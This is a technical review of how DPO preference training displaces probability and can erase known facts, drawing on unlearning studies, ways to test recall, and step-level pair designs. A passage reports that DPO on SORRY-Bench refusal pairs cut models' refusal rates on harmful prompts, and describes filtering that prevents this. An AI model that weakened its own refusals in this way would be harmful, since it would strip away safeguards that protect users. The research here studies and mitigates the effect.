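This score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition for the chosen response, but uses summed embeddings instead of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. Computing the score takes one pass through the dataset and no training.

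Razin and colleagues computed CHES scores for every pair in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and took five groups of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. They then trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each group separately. For all three models, groups with higher scores produced more displacement. Training on high-scoring groups severely reduced the chosen responses' probability, while training on the lowest-scoring groups raised it. There was no such pattern when groups were ranked by edit distance, which counts how many changes turn one response into the other, or by the similarity of the two responses' final hidden embeddings.

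Length probably accounts for part of this success. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the dot products between hidden embeddings were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score, a tendency Razin and colleagues noticed in their data. If all the embeddings were identical unit vectors, CHES would reduce to *T_w*(*T_l* − *T_w*), where *T_w* and *T_l* are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. The Donne pair, with 15 and 25 words, would then score +150 from length alone. A longer rejected response also contributes more downward terms to plain DPO, so comparing CHES with a ranking by length alone would show how much the embeddings add.

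### A model trained to refuse that refused less often

In a safety experiment, Razin and colleagues took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, and sampled two responses to each from the model they were about to train. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and they preferred refusals. When both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

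DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates also fell on held-out prompts. The models already refused most of the prompts before training, so both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. Training penalized one refusal for being slightly worse than another, much as it had penalized "Never" in favor of "No", and probability moved to answers that complied.

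This is similar to the problem of correct content in rejected responses. The rejected refusal was mostly right, and penalizing it reduced the behavior both responses shared.

To avoid selecting pairs by length, the researchers divided the embedding sums by the number of tokens and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on this subset raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term that keeps up the probability of the chosen response also prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering increased them more. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

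Filtering mostly removed pairs in which both responses refused or both complied. Training on either group alone lowered the refusal rate, so penalizing refusals was not the only cause. Filtering discards at least 85% of the data, which may be acceptable when the goal is a single behavior like refusal. Razin and colleagues left open whether it improves general instruction following, where the discarded pairs may contain useful differences in quality.

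### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that penalizing a token moves probability mainly to the most likely token, and can also take probability from tokens that received no penalty. They call this the squeezing effect.

Take a softmax with four options, A to D. If training penalizes one option with a step of size *s*, each option's logit rises by *s* times its current probability, and the penalized option's logit also falls by *s*. With *s* = 1, the results are as follows:

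| Option | Before | Penalize D | Penalize B | Raise B and penalize D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.806 | 0.877 | 0.526 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.056 | 0.408 |
| C | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| D | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

When training penalizes D, which was already unlikely, D loses only 0.016 in probability, but A gains 0.106. B and C account for 85% of that gain, because raising A's logit increases the softmax denominator, which lowers every other option's share. When training penalizes B instead, most of A's gain comes from B, and only about 19% comes from C and D. The side effects are therefore largest, relative to the intended change, when the penalized option was already unlikely.

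A correct but less common statement is in the position of C, so it can lose probability when training penalizes an error that the model would hardly ever have made. Pairs written by people or by other models are more likely to contain such errors than pairs sampled from the model being trained. This may be one reason Gu and colleagues got better results from the model's own samples. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same dependence in models that process both images and text, where squeezing occurs when the rejected response is easy to rule out.

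Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, unrelated sentences and random strings of words. Almost all of these lost probability under DPO. To find out where the probability went, they recorded the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response. The combined log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data). The tokens need not make sense as a sequence. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

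They also tested the explanation by making the rejected responses more likely before DPO, which should help if their low probability causes the problem. To do this, they ran SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses, followed by ordinary DPO. The other responses then lost probability more slowly. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to the baseline's 69% of the time, and Claude 3 preferred them 60% of the time.

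The last column of the four-option table shows the main objection to squeezing as a full explanation. DPO pairs each penalty on a rejected response with an increase for the chosen one, and when both follow the same text, the parts that cause squeezing cancel. Option B then rises from 0.20 to 0.41. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting, with single-token responses and a fixed hidden embedding, the chosen response never loses probability. They conclude that an explanation of displacement must include changes to the hidden embeddings. The proof also shows that squeezing pressure can exist without displacement, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats them as the same effect.

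Ren replies to this objection in a thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025). Both responses follow the same prompt, so the two pushes can cancel completely at the first token. As the responses diverge, the cancellation weakens, and squeezing can build up over the rest of the text. Ren tested this in a toy model with 16 tokens that predicts each token from the one before. Upward pushes alone made its predictions more even, while equal numbers of upward and downward pushes on random sequences concentrated them on a few tokens. Ren also argues that a chosen response loses probability largely because the penalties in all the other pairs, though individually weak, add up. This is compatible with Razin and colleagues' theory, which also allows other pairs to contribute to the loss.

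### When displacement is harmless and penalties are useful

A fall in the log-probability of chosen responses is a poor measure of damage. Razin and colleagues infer that such falls are often harmless in general instruction following, because developers have used DPO successfully to improve it. Open-ended prompts have many good answers, so probability lost by one can easily move to another. Nearly any fall does harm on a mathematics problem, which has few correct answers, and Razin and colleagues suggest that this may explain earlier reports that DPO lowers scores on mathematics and reasoning. Factual questions also have few correct answers, although the same fact can be worded in many ways.

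The penalties may also do some good. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) separated the upward and downward parts of the DPO update. They trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback, collected the trained models' answers to new prompts, and measured at earlier checkpoints whether each part of the update made those answers more likely.

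On new prompts from UltraFeedback, the upward part had the most influence on Pythia's answers, and the penalties had no clear role. On prompts from HH-RLHF, a different dataset, the penalties at first pushed Pythia away from its eventual answers. Later in training they pushed toward those answers, while the upward part pushed away from them. In Qwen, too, the penalties supported the final answers only in the later phase. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may contribute to DPO's advantage over SFT on unfamiliar prompts.

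That doesn't show that penalties improve generalization. The method measures movement toward the final model's answer, good or bad, and the researchers caution that the contrast doesn't indicate better or worse performance. The study does give a reason not to remove penalties altogether. It also limits what can be concluded from the squeezing effect. Penalties steered the model consistently when Wang and colleagues trained with penalties alone, but their role in DPO changed during training, so the effect of a single penalty doesn't reliably predict the effect of penalties over a whole run.

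### Shared words or similar representations?

Similar representations can cause displacement even when the responses share no words. In Razin and colleagues' single-word experiments, "No" lost almost all its probability in OLMo-1B, although "No" and "Never" are different tokens with no text after them. Yuan and colleagues' experiment suggests that shared words matter too, because a longer identical ending led to a larger fall in probability. But identical endings also give the model similar hidden embeddings, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the words.

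Razin and colleagues' full formula multiplies the two causes together. Each position in the chosen response interacts with each position in the rejected one, with a strength equal to the similarity of their hidden embeddings times a coefficient. The coefficient compares the prediction errors at the two positions. A prediction error is the difference between the token that came next and the probabilities the model had assigned. CHES replaces all these coefficients with 1, on the grounds that most are positive in practice.

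Counting shared words can mislead. If the same word comes next in both responses and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 each time, the coefficient is at most 0.02. If the next words differ, but the model gave 0.9 to the same third word in both places, the coefficient is about 0.8, because the correction at both positions is to make that third word less likely. Two different but surprising words can therefore add much more to displacement than a shared word that the model predicts easily.

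This helps to reconcile Pal and colleagues' result with the finding that edit distance does not predict displacement in UltraFeedback. In a controlled pair with one altered word, nearly everything else matches, including the hidden embeddings. In ordinary answers, two responses can have similar or different embeddings whether they share many words or few. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise links displacement to pairs that are similar by model-dependent measures.

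Responses can have similar representations without having similar content. Ren and Sutherland measured how training on one kind of response affected others, and found that responses written by ChatGPT strongly affected one another regardless of their meaning. Penalizing one response may therefore also lower the probability of another that shares its style, even when the two state different facts.

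None of these experiments varies word overlap while holding representation similarity fixed, so they don't show how much of the drop in probability each cause accounts for. A direct test would compare pairs that state the same fact in different words with pairs that use the same words to state different facts, matched for length and for the probability the model assigns them.

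## Testing whether a model has lost facts it knew

A fall in a statement's log-probability means that training has made that wording less likely, but the model may still give the fact when a user asks for it. To check whether it does, developers have to question the model in several wordings before and after training, and compare its answers about facts in rejected responses with its answers about facts that the training didn't cover.

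### Choosing the facts

Developers start the test before training by sampling pairs from the preference dataset. They split the rejected responses into statements, check each one against a reliable source, and sort the words into the four kinds of content in the Donne pair. They include the errors in the test to see whether training had any effect. If the error "the Holy Sonnets" keeps its probability, the facts elsewhere may have kept theirs only because the run was too short or too weak to change anything.

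The next step is to find out which facts the model knows before preference training, since it can only lose those. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) do this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* with a method called SLiCK. The model answers the same question several times, each time after a different random set of worked examples. A fact is "highly known" if the model is consistently right and "unknown" if it never is. Kaplan and colleagues discard the facts in between, which suits their purpose, but a test of preference training should keep those facts as a separate group because they may be lost first.

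### Log-probabilities before and after training

Developers then record each statement's log-probability in up to three places: after the chosen text, after the rejected text, and after a plain question about the fact. A drop after the rejected text is the direct result of the penalty. A drop after the question matters more because users will look for the fact by asking about it.

Even that fall can mislead, since DPO lowered the probability of almost everything that Ren and Sutherland tracked. It is more informative to track the lead of a true answer over a false one. For a question *q*, the lead is

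$$L = \log \pi_\theta(\text{true} \mid q) - \log \pi_\theta(\text{false} \mid q)$$

Suppose the question is what office Donne held, the true answer is "Dean of St Paul's" and the false one is "Dean of Westminster". During training, the log-probability of the true answer falls from −2 to −4 and that of the false answer from −5 to −8. The true answer's lead grows from 3 to 4, so it goes from about 20 times as likely as the false one to about 55 times. If the false answer had stayed at −5, the lead would have shrunk to 1, and the true answer would be less than three times as likely. Because the result depends on which false answer is used, it helps to try several, including any wrong answers the model gives after training.

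### Asking in other wordings

A model can answer a question correctly in one form after failing it in another. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for unlearning, which means making a model forget chosen content without retraining it from scratch. Its targets are 200 famous people, and its tests include direct questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice, reversed questions whose answer is the person's name, and questions in other languages.

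They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer questions about a person with phrases such as "I do not know the answer". Its score on direct questions about that person fell from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. Direct questions alone would have made it look as if the model had lost most of what it knew about the person.

A person or a judge model should score answers by meaning, because a model that still knows a fact can state it in new words. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with code in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. They ran functions from the training data and the model's versions of them on the same inputs, then compared the results. Comparing the text instead missed 92.2% of the functions that this test flagged as memorized by OLMo-3-32B. The scorer should also record whether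 a failed answer is an invention, a refusal or unreadable text.

### Sampling many answers

A fact that no longer appears in the first answer may still turn up in the twentieth. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* answers is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose training lowers *p* from 0.6 to 0.05. A user who asks once now gets the right answer 5% of the time instead of 60%, but at least one of 64 samples is still right 96% of the time. The model produces the fact much less often but hasn't lost it. If *p* were 0.001, at least one of the 64 samples would be right only about 6% of the time.

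Sampling can't prove that a fact is gone. If none of 256 answers is correct, the model's chance of answering correctly (*p*) could still be as high as about 1.2%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Sampling can also make a lost fact look present, because a model that guesses between a few options will soon give the right one. To allow for guessing, developers can ask similar questions about facts the model never knew and use the success rate as a baseline. The samples should also cover several wordings of the question, unlike those in Gu and colleagues' test.

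Kaplan and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on facts it already knows teaches it the question format without harming its recall of other facts. A short round of such training, on facts outside the test, could therefore be another way to restore answers that preference training had made less accessible, which would show that the model still had those facts.

### Comparing with a run on chosen responses only

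A confirmed loss may have a cause other than the rejected responses. To check, developers can fine-tune another copy of the starting model with SFT on the chosen responses alone. If this copy forgets as much as the DPO model, the penalties on rejected responses probably didn't cause the loss. If only the DPO model forgets, the penalties are the likely cause.

The comparison is imperfect because the two runs also differ in how much they learn from the chosen responses. DPO's upward push on a chosen response weakens as the margin grows. Comparing several checkpoints from each run would show whether the conclusion depends on when training stops.

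| Result after preference training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The original sentence is less probable, but answers in other words are still correct | A change in wording |
| Direct questions get refusals, but fill-in-the-blank sentences get correct answers | A change in when the model answers |
| The right answer is rare but appears more often than guessing would produce | The fact is harder to reach |
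| The right answer never beats guessing, in any wording or after format training | Consistent with a lost fact |
| The chosen-only run shows the same drop | New facts, errors or style in the chosen responses |
| Facts absent from the preference data drop equally | A general change in the model |

### Rejecting memorized code on purpose

Unlearning experiments give the strongest evidence, because the researchers know which content they penalized and test for it afterwards. Some experiments use DPO with the unwanted content as the rejected response. Others use negative preference optimization (NPO), which keeps DPO's penalty on the rejected response but drops the chosen response.

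Meeus and colleagues took 275 Python functions that OLMo-3-32B had memorized during midtraining, a late part of its pretraining. The model could reproduce the text or behavior of each function from the code leading up to it, while a checkpoint from before midtraining could not. They trained the model for ten epochs with these functions as the rejected responses, testing four options for the chosen response. Utility in the table is the average of three scores, each divided by the original model's score. Two are coding benchmark scores, and the third measures how similar the model's output is to the original model's on 200 other prompts.

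| Method | Chosen response | Memorization | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | None | Down to the earlier checkpoint's level | About 0.75 |
| DPO | The earlier checkpoint's attempt | Down to the earlier checkpoint's level | About 0.75 |
| DPO | A different function sampled from the model itself | Down to a similar level | About 0.80 |
| DPO | A different function written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reduced | Above 0.9 |

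DPO can make a model stop producing content it had memorized. The side effects depended heavily on the chosen response, even though the rejected functions were the same in every run. Meeus and colleagues attribute the difference to the positive signal from the chosen response, because valid code shares many patterns with the memorized code and a good alternative helps the model keep them.

The utility scores don't show how much ability the model lost. If both coding benchmarks stayed the same and the similarity score fell to 0.25, the average would be 0.75 with no loss of coding skill. The drop in memorization is also open to interpretation. Tests of behavior detected forgetting sooner than comparisons of text, probably because one altered branch can change a function's output. Meeus and colleagues warn that a function can seem forgotten even when its core logic is largely intact.

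Ordinary preference training is much gentler than this, because it often lasts a single epoch and correct content makes up only part of most rejected responses. The sampled and rewritten functions also had to behave differently from the original, so those pairs taught the model to write something else instead of the original. In the Donne pair, by contrast, the chosen response doesn't contradict anything true in the rejected one.

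### Rejecting true descriptions in favor of false ones

Jin and colleagues applied the same idea to facts. For each famous person, they had the model write a factual description to use as the rejected response and a deliberately false one to use as the chosen response. They also tried NPO and gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of the true text without a reference model. The table shows average results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct over 100 people, each forgotten in a separate run that updated all the model's parameters. TriviaQA is a benchmark of general-knowledge questions.

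| Training | Facts about the person | Related facts | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 90.7 | 53.5 |
| Gradient ascent on true text | 41.9 | 79.0 | 52.5 |
| NPO on true text | 26.2 | 72.6 | 41.2 |
| DPO, false text over true text | 41.9 | 55.2 | 25.8 |

Under all three methods, the penalty also lowered scores on questions about facts related to the target. For Stephen King, one such question is which actor plays Jack Torrance in the film of *The Shining*.

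DPO halved the model's TriviaQA score (last row), and the false chosen text probably caused most of that drop, rather than the rejection of true statements. Gradient ascent removed just as much knowledge of the person but lowered the score by only one point. NPO removed more and still lowered the score less than half as much as DPO did. Jin and colleagues also blame the false chosen text for encouraging hallucination. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method, which could explain some of the gap between methods.

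NPO's loss of 12 points is better evidence that the penalty itself does harm, because that run used no false text. Training against true statements about one person reduced recall of facts that mostly had nothing to do with that person. The result did not recur in Phi-3 Mini, a smaller model. DPO roughly halved that model's score on the target people, from 51.8 to 26.6, and lowered its score on related facts from 58.3 to 40.1. Its TriviaQA score stayed at 15.1, but that was already so low that it had little room to fall.

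The size of the update also mattered. When Jin and colleagues trained Llama with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and freezes the rest, DPO lowered the score on the target people to only 69.5, and the TriviaQA score rose slightly to 55.5.

### What takes the place of a suppressed fact

When a model stops giving a fact, it matters a great deal in practice whether it admits ignorance or invents another fact. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined this in *GUARD*, using a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before the final answer. They used gradient ascent to make the model forget some of the facts it had learned about fictional authors, then tracked the probability of three groups of tokens: those from the original fact, those from alternative facts, and those typical of a refusal. As the original fact lost probability, alternative facts gained it, most sharply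 near the final answer, and hardly any went to refusals.

In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) used the same benchmark and had a judge model sort the answers that no longer revealed the forgotten fact into inventions, refusals and incoherent text. For gradient ascent and two variants designed to also preserve other knowledge, between 92% and 96% of these answers contained inventions on the two larger sets of facts. On the smallest set, the share ranged from 53% to 100%, but each figure is based on about 15 answers or fewer.

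These percentages exclude answers that still gave the original fact, which were the majority. On the largest set, with 400 questions, gradient ascent suppressed the fact in 19% of answers, or about 76, and 72 of those were inventions. Inventions were therefore about 18% of all answers and 95% of those in which the fact was suppressed.

Training on refusals helped only partly. After Maccoby and Wang fine-tuned a model on reasoning that ended in "I don't know," 19% to 39% of its answers that lacked the original fact were still invented.

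Unlike these methods, DPO also raises the probability of a chosen response. When the chosen response states the same fact, probability taken from the rejected response can shift to another correct statement of it. In the Donne pair, the chosen response doesn't include the quotation about the continent, so the quotation is closer to a fact under gradient ascent. If the penalty on it spread to direct questions, the model would be more likely to misquote the line than to refuse to answer.

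An invented answer doesn't prove that the model has lost the original fact. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of knowledge in a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. They compared the hidden states for each question about a subject with those for a version without the subject's name. In ten models, the differences pointed in similar directions for Harry Potter, which the models knew, and in scattered directions for invented authors. After unlearning by DPO and four other methods, these measurements correlated with how easily attackers could recover the knowledge. But the correlation was positive for some types of attack and negative for others, so hidden states can't yet replace questioning and sampling.

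### Knowledge scores after ordinary preference training

Benchmark scores from before and after preference training are weaker evidence, because they don't show which facts appeared in the rejected responses. They do show whether large losses are common. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, tested two models before and after DPO on general chat data:

| Benchmark | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after |
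|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 59.7 | 57.4 | 65.7 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 38.8 | 31.8 | 75.7 | 75.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 43.0 | 53.1 | 51.7 | 56.3 |

Mistral lost 2.3 points on MMLU and 7 on mathematics, while Llama's scores on both barely changed. Llama trained on pairs of its own responses, while Mistral's pairs came from a range of other models. Mistral's larger losses fit the squeezing effect, which is stronger when the rejected response was already unlikely, but the models and training settings also differed.

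Both models scored higher on TruthfulQA, but this doesn't cancel out a loss on MMLU. TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, so a model can improve by becoming more cautious as well as by recalling facts better.

The same rejected responses also did different amounts of harm under different loss functions, so correct content in them doesn't lead to a fixed loss of knowledge. Liu and colleagues' own method gives less weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. On the Mistral pairs, it left MMLU at 59.6, almost exactly where it began, although the mathematics score still fell to 33.0.

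Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, found a much wider range of outcomes. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on eight sets of commonsense questions, then trained it to follow instructions using SFT followed by one of several preference methods. Their method, RoPO, rotates the model's weights while keeping the angles between them fixed, on the theory that those angles encode knowledge. The last column shows the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.

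| Preference method | Average on commonsense questions | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after commonsense training) | 85.0 | 74.2 | 3.4 |
| DPO | 83.8 | 73.0 | 11.6 |
| SimPO | 70.5 | 33.6 | 12.7 |
| R-DPO | 70.4 | 25.3 | 11.4 |
| IPO | 85.1 | 74.9 | 7.6 |
| DPO with LoRA | 85.0 | 74.4 | 9.4 |
| RoPO | 85.4 | 74.7 | 13.7 |

DPO lowered the average score by little more than a point. SimPO and R-DPO lowered it by about 15 points, but their scores on yes-or-no questions suggest that most of this drop was not forgetting. A model could get about half of these questions right by guessing, but these two scored 34% and 25%. They had probably stopped answering in a form that the scoring could recognize, or developed a strong bias toward one answer. Yang and colleagues interpret the drops as lost knowledge, but these scores aren't enough to establish that.

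Models trained with IPO or LoRA kept their commonsense scores but learned less from the preference data than models trained with ordinary DPO. Models trained with RoPO kept their scores without learning less. When Yang and colleagues trained on mathematics preference pairs instead, DPO raised the GSM8K score from 75.1 to 77.3 but lowered the score on ARC, a set of science questions, from 58.9 to 57.2.

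Multiple-choice tests like MMLU and ARC could also miss a real loss, because a model may recognize the right answer among four options after it has stopped producing that answer on its own. Stable scores on these tests show that general knowledge has survived in some form, but they are weak evidence that the model can still complete a quotation.

### New facts in the chosen responses

A model can also forget facts because it is learning others. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions whose answers it knew and 8,000 whose answers it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy on these rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy ended at 95.8%. The experiment had no rejected responses, so negative gradients can't explain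 the drop.

Preference data can have the same effect when a stronger model writes the chosen responses, since they may contain facts that the model being trained hasn't learned. In the experiment, most of the forgetting came after the first epoch or two, so a single epoch of preference training may end before the forgetting becomes serious. Kaplan and colleagues also found forgetting with more ordinary data. After SFT on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset, accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below its peak.

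They traced the cause to interference between similar items. Teaching the model about invented places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", damaged its knowledge of real places, while teaching it up to a million facts about random identifiers did almost no harm. The facts most at risk therefore probably resemble the new ones, and a fair set of comparison facts should include some that are close to the training material and some that are far from it.

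Two changes reduced forgetting in these SFT experiments, and both could help diagnose why a model loses facts after preference training. Updating only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, kept accuracy on known facts at 93.1%, but the model learned almost none of the new facts. Adding a term that keeps the model's predictions close to those of an earlier checkpoint reduced forgetting to about 2 points and still let the model learn. If either change prevents forgetting in the chosen-only run, new facts are the likely cause.

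### Errors, refusals and changes of format

Chosen responses can contain errors as well as new facts, and DPO raises the probability of false statements in them just as it does for true ones. A human or reward model that favors confident, detailed answers may often choose responses with errors. In an extreme example, Jin and colleagues ran DPO with chosen responses that were deliberately false. Developers who find more hallucinations after preference training should fact-check the chosen responses too.

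Training a model to refuse some questions can make it refuse others too. When Jin and colleagues trained Llama to say it knew nothing about one person, its score on direct questions about related subjects fell from 85.3 to 45.6. Its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences about the same subjects fell only from 95.6 to 86.9, so the model had kept most of that knowledge.

The same training raised the TriviaQA score from 53.5 to 59.3. Training the model to say "I do not know" can't have taught it any trivia. It probably learned to give shorter answers, which score higher under a rule that penalizes extra words. Changes in format can therefore produce false gains as well as false losses.

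### Following facts from real rejected responses

The main gap in the evidence is that none of these studies tracks what happens during training to individual correct facts or quotations in the rejected responses of an ordinary preference dataset. The unlearning experiments track specific content, but they deliberately use whole passages as rejected responses and often train the model on a false or different replacement. The benchmark studies use ordinary preference data but test unrelated facts. Yamamoto and Kawahara come closest, but most of their rejected answers were correct as a whole.

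A randomized experiment could fill the gap. Researchers would find rejected responses that each contain a correct statement they can remove without spoiling the text, then toss a coin to decide whether to remove it. They would train a single model on all the pairs and test it on every fact, in several wordings. Because both groups of facts go through the same training run, new facts, refusals and changes of format should affect them about equally, and any difference in recall would come from penalizing the statements left in.

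Suppose each group has 1,000 facts, and after training the model recalls 70% of the facts that stayed in the rejected responses and 76% of those that were removed. The 6-point difference would be large enough to show a real effect, since its standard error would be about 2 points. Detecting a 1-point difference would require about 16,000 facts per group.

The experiment would miss damage that spreads evenly to both groups, the way NPO's damage spread to facts about other subjects in TriviaQA. The chosen-only run would still be needed to detect it.

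## Building pairs that keep correct steps out of the comparison

A preference loss is computed only on the tokens of the two responses. Developers can therefore protect correct content by moving it into the prompt, where the model still reads it, and comparing only what comes next. This is easiest in mathematics and code, where solutions have distinct steps and a program can check the result.

### Step-DPO

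Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, built such pairs for mathematics. They observed that most wrong solutions start out right and go wrong partway through, so rejecting the whole solution also penalizes the correct steps before the error. Their procedure has three stages:

1. The model solves problems with known answers, numbering its steps. Developers keep the solutions that end in a wrong answer.
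2. A person or GPT-4 checks the steps in order and stops at the first wrong one, which becomes the rejected step.
3. The model continues several times from the correct steps before the error. The first new step of a continuation that reaches the right answer becomes the chosen step.

With *x* as the problem, *s_{<k}* as the correct steps before step *k*, and *s_w* and *s_l* as the right and wrong versions of step *k*, the loss is

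$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}\right)\right]$$

This is the ordinary DPO loss with a longer prompt and shorter responses.

Suppose pens come in packs of three that cost 2 dollars each. Maya buys 12 pens, pays with a 20-dollar note, and wants to know her change. The model writes:

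- Step 1: 12 ÷ 3 = 4, so Maya buys 4 packs.
- Step 2: The packs cost 4 + 2 = 6 dollars.
- Step 3: The change is 20 − 6 = 14 dollars.

Step 2 adds where it should multiply. Step 3 subtracts correctly, but from the wrong total. In an ordinary pair, the chosen response might be an independent solution that works out the price of one pen and never mentions packs. Step-DPO instead puts step 1 in the prompt and samples a new step 2, such as "The packs cost 4 × 2 = 8 dollars." The table compares the terms under plain DPO, excluding words that also appear in the independent solution.

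| Part of the wrong solution | Ordinary pair | Step-DPO pair |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | −1 | No term; part of the prompt |
| "The packs cost 4" | −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| "+" and "6" | −1 | −1 |
| "2 =" and "dollars" | −1 | +1 after "×", −1 after "+" |
| Step 3 | −1 | No term; left out |

Step 1 is protected here because the new step is sampled after the same opening and both responses end after one step. Moving step 1 into the prompt isn't what protects it, since its terms would have cancelled anyway, by the net-push rule, if both solutions had opened with it. In the Donne pair, the same procedure would end the prompt at "John Donne wrote it in" and compare only the two titles. The quotation about the continent would drop out of training.

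Lai and colleagues compared the two methods on MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems, using 5,000 training pairs:

| Model | SFT | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |

Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the smaller model's gain over DPO could be due to chance. The larger model's gain is more convincing. With about 10,000 pairs, the smaller model stayed at 55.8 and the larger one reached 64.7. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the correct early steps kept their probability, so the results support the method more directly than the explanation for it.

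The source of the chosen step may matter too. The smaller model scored only 55.1 when GPT-4 corrected the wrong steps. The difference is small but consistent with Gu and colleagues' finding that pairs sampled from the model itself work better.

The approach also suits agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends pairing actions that two attempts took on the same web page in the same state, where an automatic checker passed one action and failed the other. Training then doesn't penalize the first eight actions of an attempt that failed at its ninth.

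### Pivotal token search

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, describes pairs that differ in a single token. To find them, the developers estimate the model's chance of success at different points in a solution by sampling many completions from each point and counting how many succeed. They check mathematics against the known answer and code against tests.

The search compares the chance of success at the start and end of a stretch of text. If the chance changes by at least a set threshold, the search splits the stretch in two and repeats the comparison on each part, down to single tokens. A token that changes the chance sharply is *pivotal*. The prompt is then the question and all the text before that token, the chosen response is a token that raises the chance of success, and the rejected response is one that lowers it.

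In a 512-token solution with one pivotal token, the search needs nine splits, each with a new estimate. At 100 completions per estimate, one pair takes about 900 completions. The difference between two estimates then has a standard error of at most 0.07, so a change of 0.2 is unlikely to be noise. Using 20 completions per estimate would take less compute, but the standard error could reach 0.16, and many apparent pivots would be noise.

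The search can also miss pivotal tokens. If the chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and then recovers to 0.6 within one stretch, it is the same at both ends, so the search doesn't examine that stretch further. Pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard questions, so to avoid wasting samples, the Phi-4 developers used only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time.

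A pivotal token often isn't a mistake. In one of the report's examples, the model can solve an equation by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but the model succeeds more often with the first, so the pair penalizes the start of the second. Pivotal token search can therefore lower the probability of correct content by design. It directly penalizes only one token, but it is meant to steer the model toward methods it handles well, not to separate correct steps from incorrect ones. *GPO* (2025) likewise favors the continuation with the higher expected success.

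Phi-4 went through two rounds of DPO, the first with about 250,000 pairs, mostly pivotal, and the second with about 850,000 pairs of full responses, which GPT-4o judged. The developers also tried the second round alone:

| Benchmark | SFT | Pivotal pairs only | Full responses only | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
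| DROP (questions about a passage) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |

Pivotal pairs produced nearly all of the gain on MATH, while full responses helped more on ArenaHard, which is scored by a GPT-4 model. The DROP score fell after training on full responses, which fits the concern about penalizing correct content, but the developers believe the benchmark's scoring misrepresents the model's performance. The two rounds also used different prompts and response sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of single-token pairs.

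### Masking the shared prefix in Marco-o1 v2

*Marco-o1 v2* creates reasoning data as a tree, in which several continuations branch off from the same steps. It pairs a branch that ends in the right answer with one that ends in a wrong answer, and masks their shared prefix in the loss.

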